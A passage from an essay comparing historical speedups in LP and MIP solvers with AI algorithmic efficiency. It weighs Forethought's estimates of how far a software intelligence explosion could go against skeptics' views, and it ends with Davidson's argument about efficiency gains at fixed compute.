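The comparison is loose because the two fields define "the same result" differently. An LP has one optimal value, which a new solver has to find and anyone can check. A language model only has to match an older model's score, and it may be worse at things the test leaves out, especially if its developers trained it on similar questions. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no proper scale. Unlike a degree Celsius, a benchmark point doesn't always represent the same increase in what it measures. Solver results can be approximate too, as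 with PDHG codes that stop at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but the user chooses the error and knows its size.

### How far away are the limits?

Some researchers expect progress under the present approach to run out within a few factors of ten. Byrnes thinks that people working on a machine learning task quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless someone finds a fundamentally different approach. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil doubt that AI systems improving their own software could gain more than about one factor of ten before progress stalled. The experiments give this view some support, since most individual ideas gain less than a factor of 2, the ideas overlap, and the largest gains need growing budgets.

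Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, puts the limits much higher. They estimate that training an AI system able to do all the work of AI researchers could still become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient.

They start by comparing AI with human learning. The brain uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn over a lifetime, by a common estimate. If the AI system uses 10²⁸, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently, and they widen this to between 100 and a million times to allow for uncertainty. They then list ways an ideal learner could beat a person.

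| Advantage over human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Study of relevant material only | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| No biological limits on wiring and learning rules | 3 to 100 |
| All the best human variations in one mind | 3 to 10 |
| A better basic learning method | 3 to 30 |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 |

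Multiplying the entries in the column gives a total gain of about 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10¹⁰ because some entries may overlap, which would count the same gain twice.

The largest item rests on the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of data per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections and takes in roughly 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, about one two-millionth of what the rule calls for. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller network with far more data could match a person with a ten-thousandth of the compute or less. But a brain may follow a completely different rule. The whole estimated range also exceeds anything on record, since the largest well-documented gain is about a hundredfold in three years, for matching GPT-2.

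Two adjustments would lower the low end considerably. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, overlap reduced the combined gain to about two thirds of its predicted size on a logarithmic scale. Davidson and Houlden made a similar cut to the top of their range but not to the bottom, which it would lower from 10⁴ to about 10^2.6. And if AI that can automate research needs only 10²⁶ operations to train, which seems more plausible given Kaplan's figures, the distance to human efficiency shrinks a hundredfold. The low end of the whole range would then be a factor of about 400, close to what the skeptics expect. The high end would still be about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would remain extremely uncertain.

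Ho leans toward the skeptics about how quickly gains would come, arguing that large gains at fixed compute would be easier to find if they were common. But Ho still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold gain in a year.

### Plateaus, unused theory and new hardware

When LP solvers falsely appeared to have reached a plateau in the mid-1980s, commercial codes still took hours on small problems, a sign that there was room for improvement. If the brain estimate is roughly right, AI learns with a 10,000th of human efficiency, which would be a similar sign. The speedrun's shrinking gains are therefore weak evidence of a general limit. They show that it is getting harder to improve one kind of model on one small task.

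The LP stall that began in 2004 supports the skeptics better, because PDHG ended it only with GPUs. Davidson and Houlden assume that computing power stays constant while AI systems improve their software, which would rule out most gains of this kind.

AI may have a backlog of unused ideas that look useless in small experiments, much as commercial MIP solvers had a backlog before CPLEX 6.5. Multi-query attention, which cuts the memory that attention needs, seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important as models grew. Testing such ideas takes large experiments, so AI researchers with unlimited time but a fixed number of chips might progress slowly. But Josephson suspects that tests on dozens or hundreds of H100s are enough to spot promising ideas.

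Even the best solver records barely reach the low end of Forethought's original range. Bixby's chained figure for MIP software and multigrid's advantage on very fine grids both exceed a factor of 10⁶, but neither reflects a typical user's gain.

### Gains at fixed compute

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that ideas which improve with scale inflate the measured rate, but argues that the inflation is small if companies compare each new model with their previous one. Once both models are Transformers, the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM no longer affects the comparison. Only ideas adopted since the previous model can inflate the result, and only through the growth in compute between the two models.

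Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that one, so at fixed compute the 2026 methods are 2.5 times as efficient.

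This argument applies to the rates that companies measure internally if, as Davidson guesses, they measure them that way. It doesn't apply to estimates that compare models from 2012 to 2023, because the Transformer's advantage had years to grow. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures for both calculations, which would show how much of their progress would continue if they stopped adding chips.
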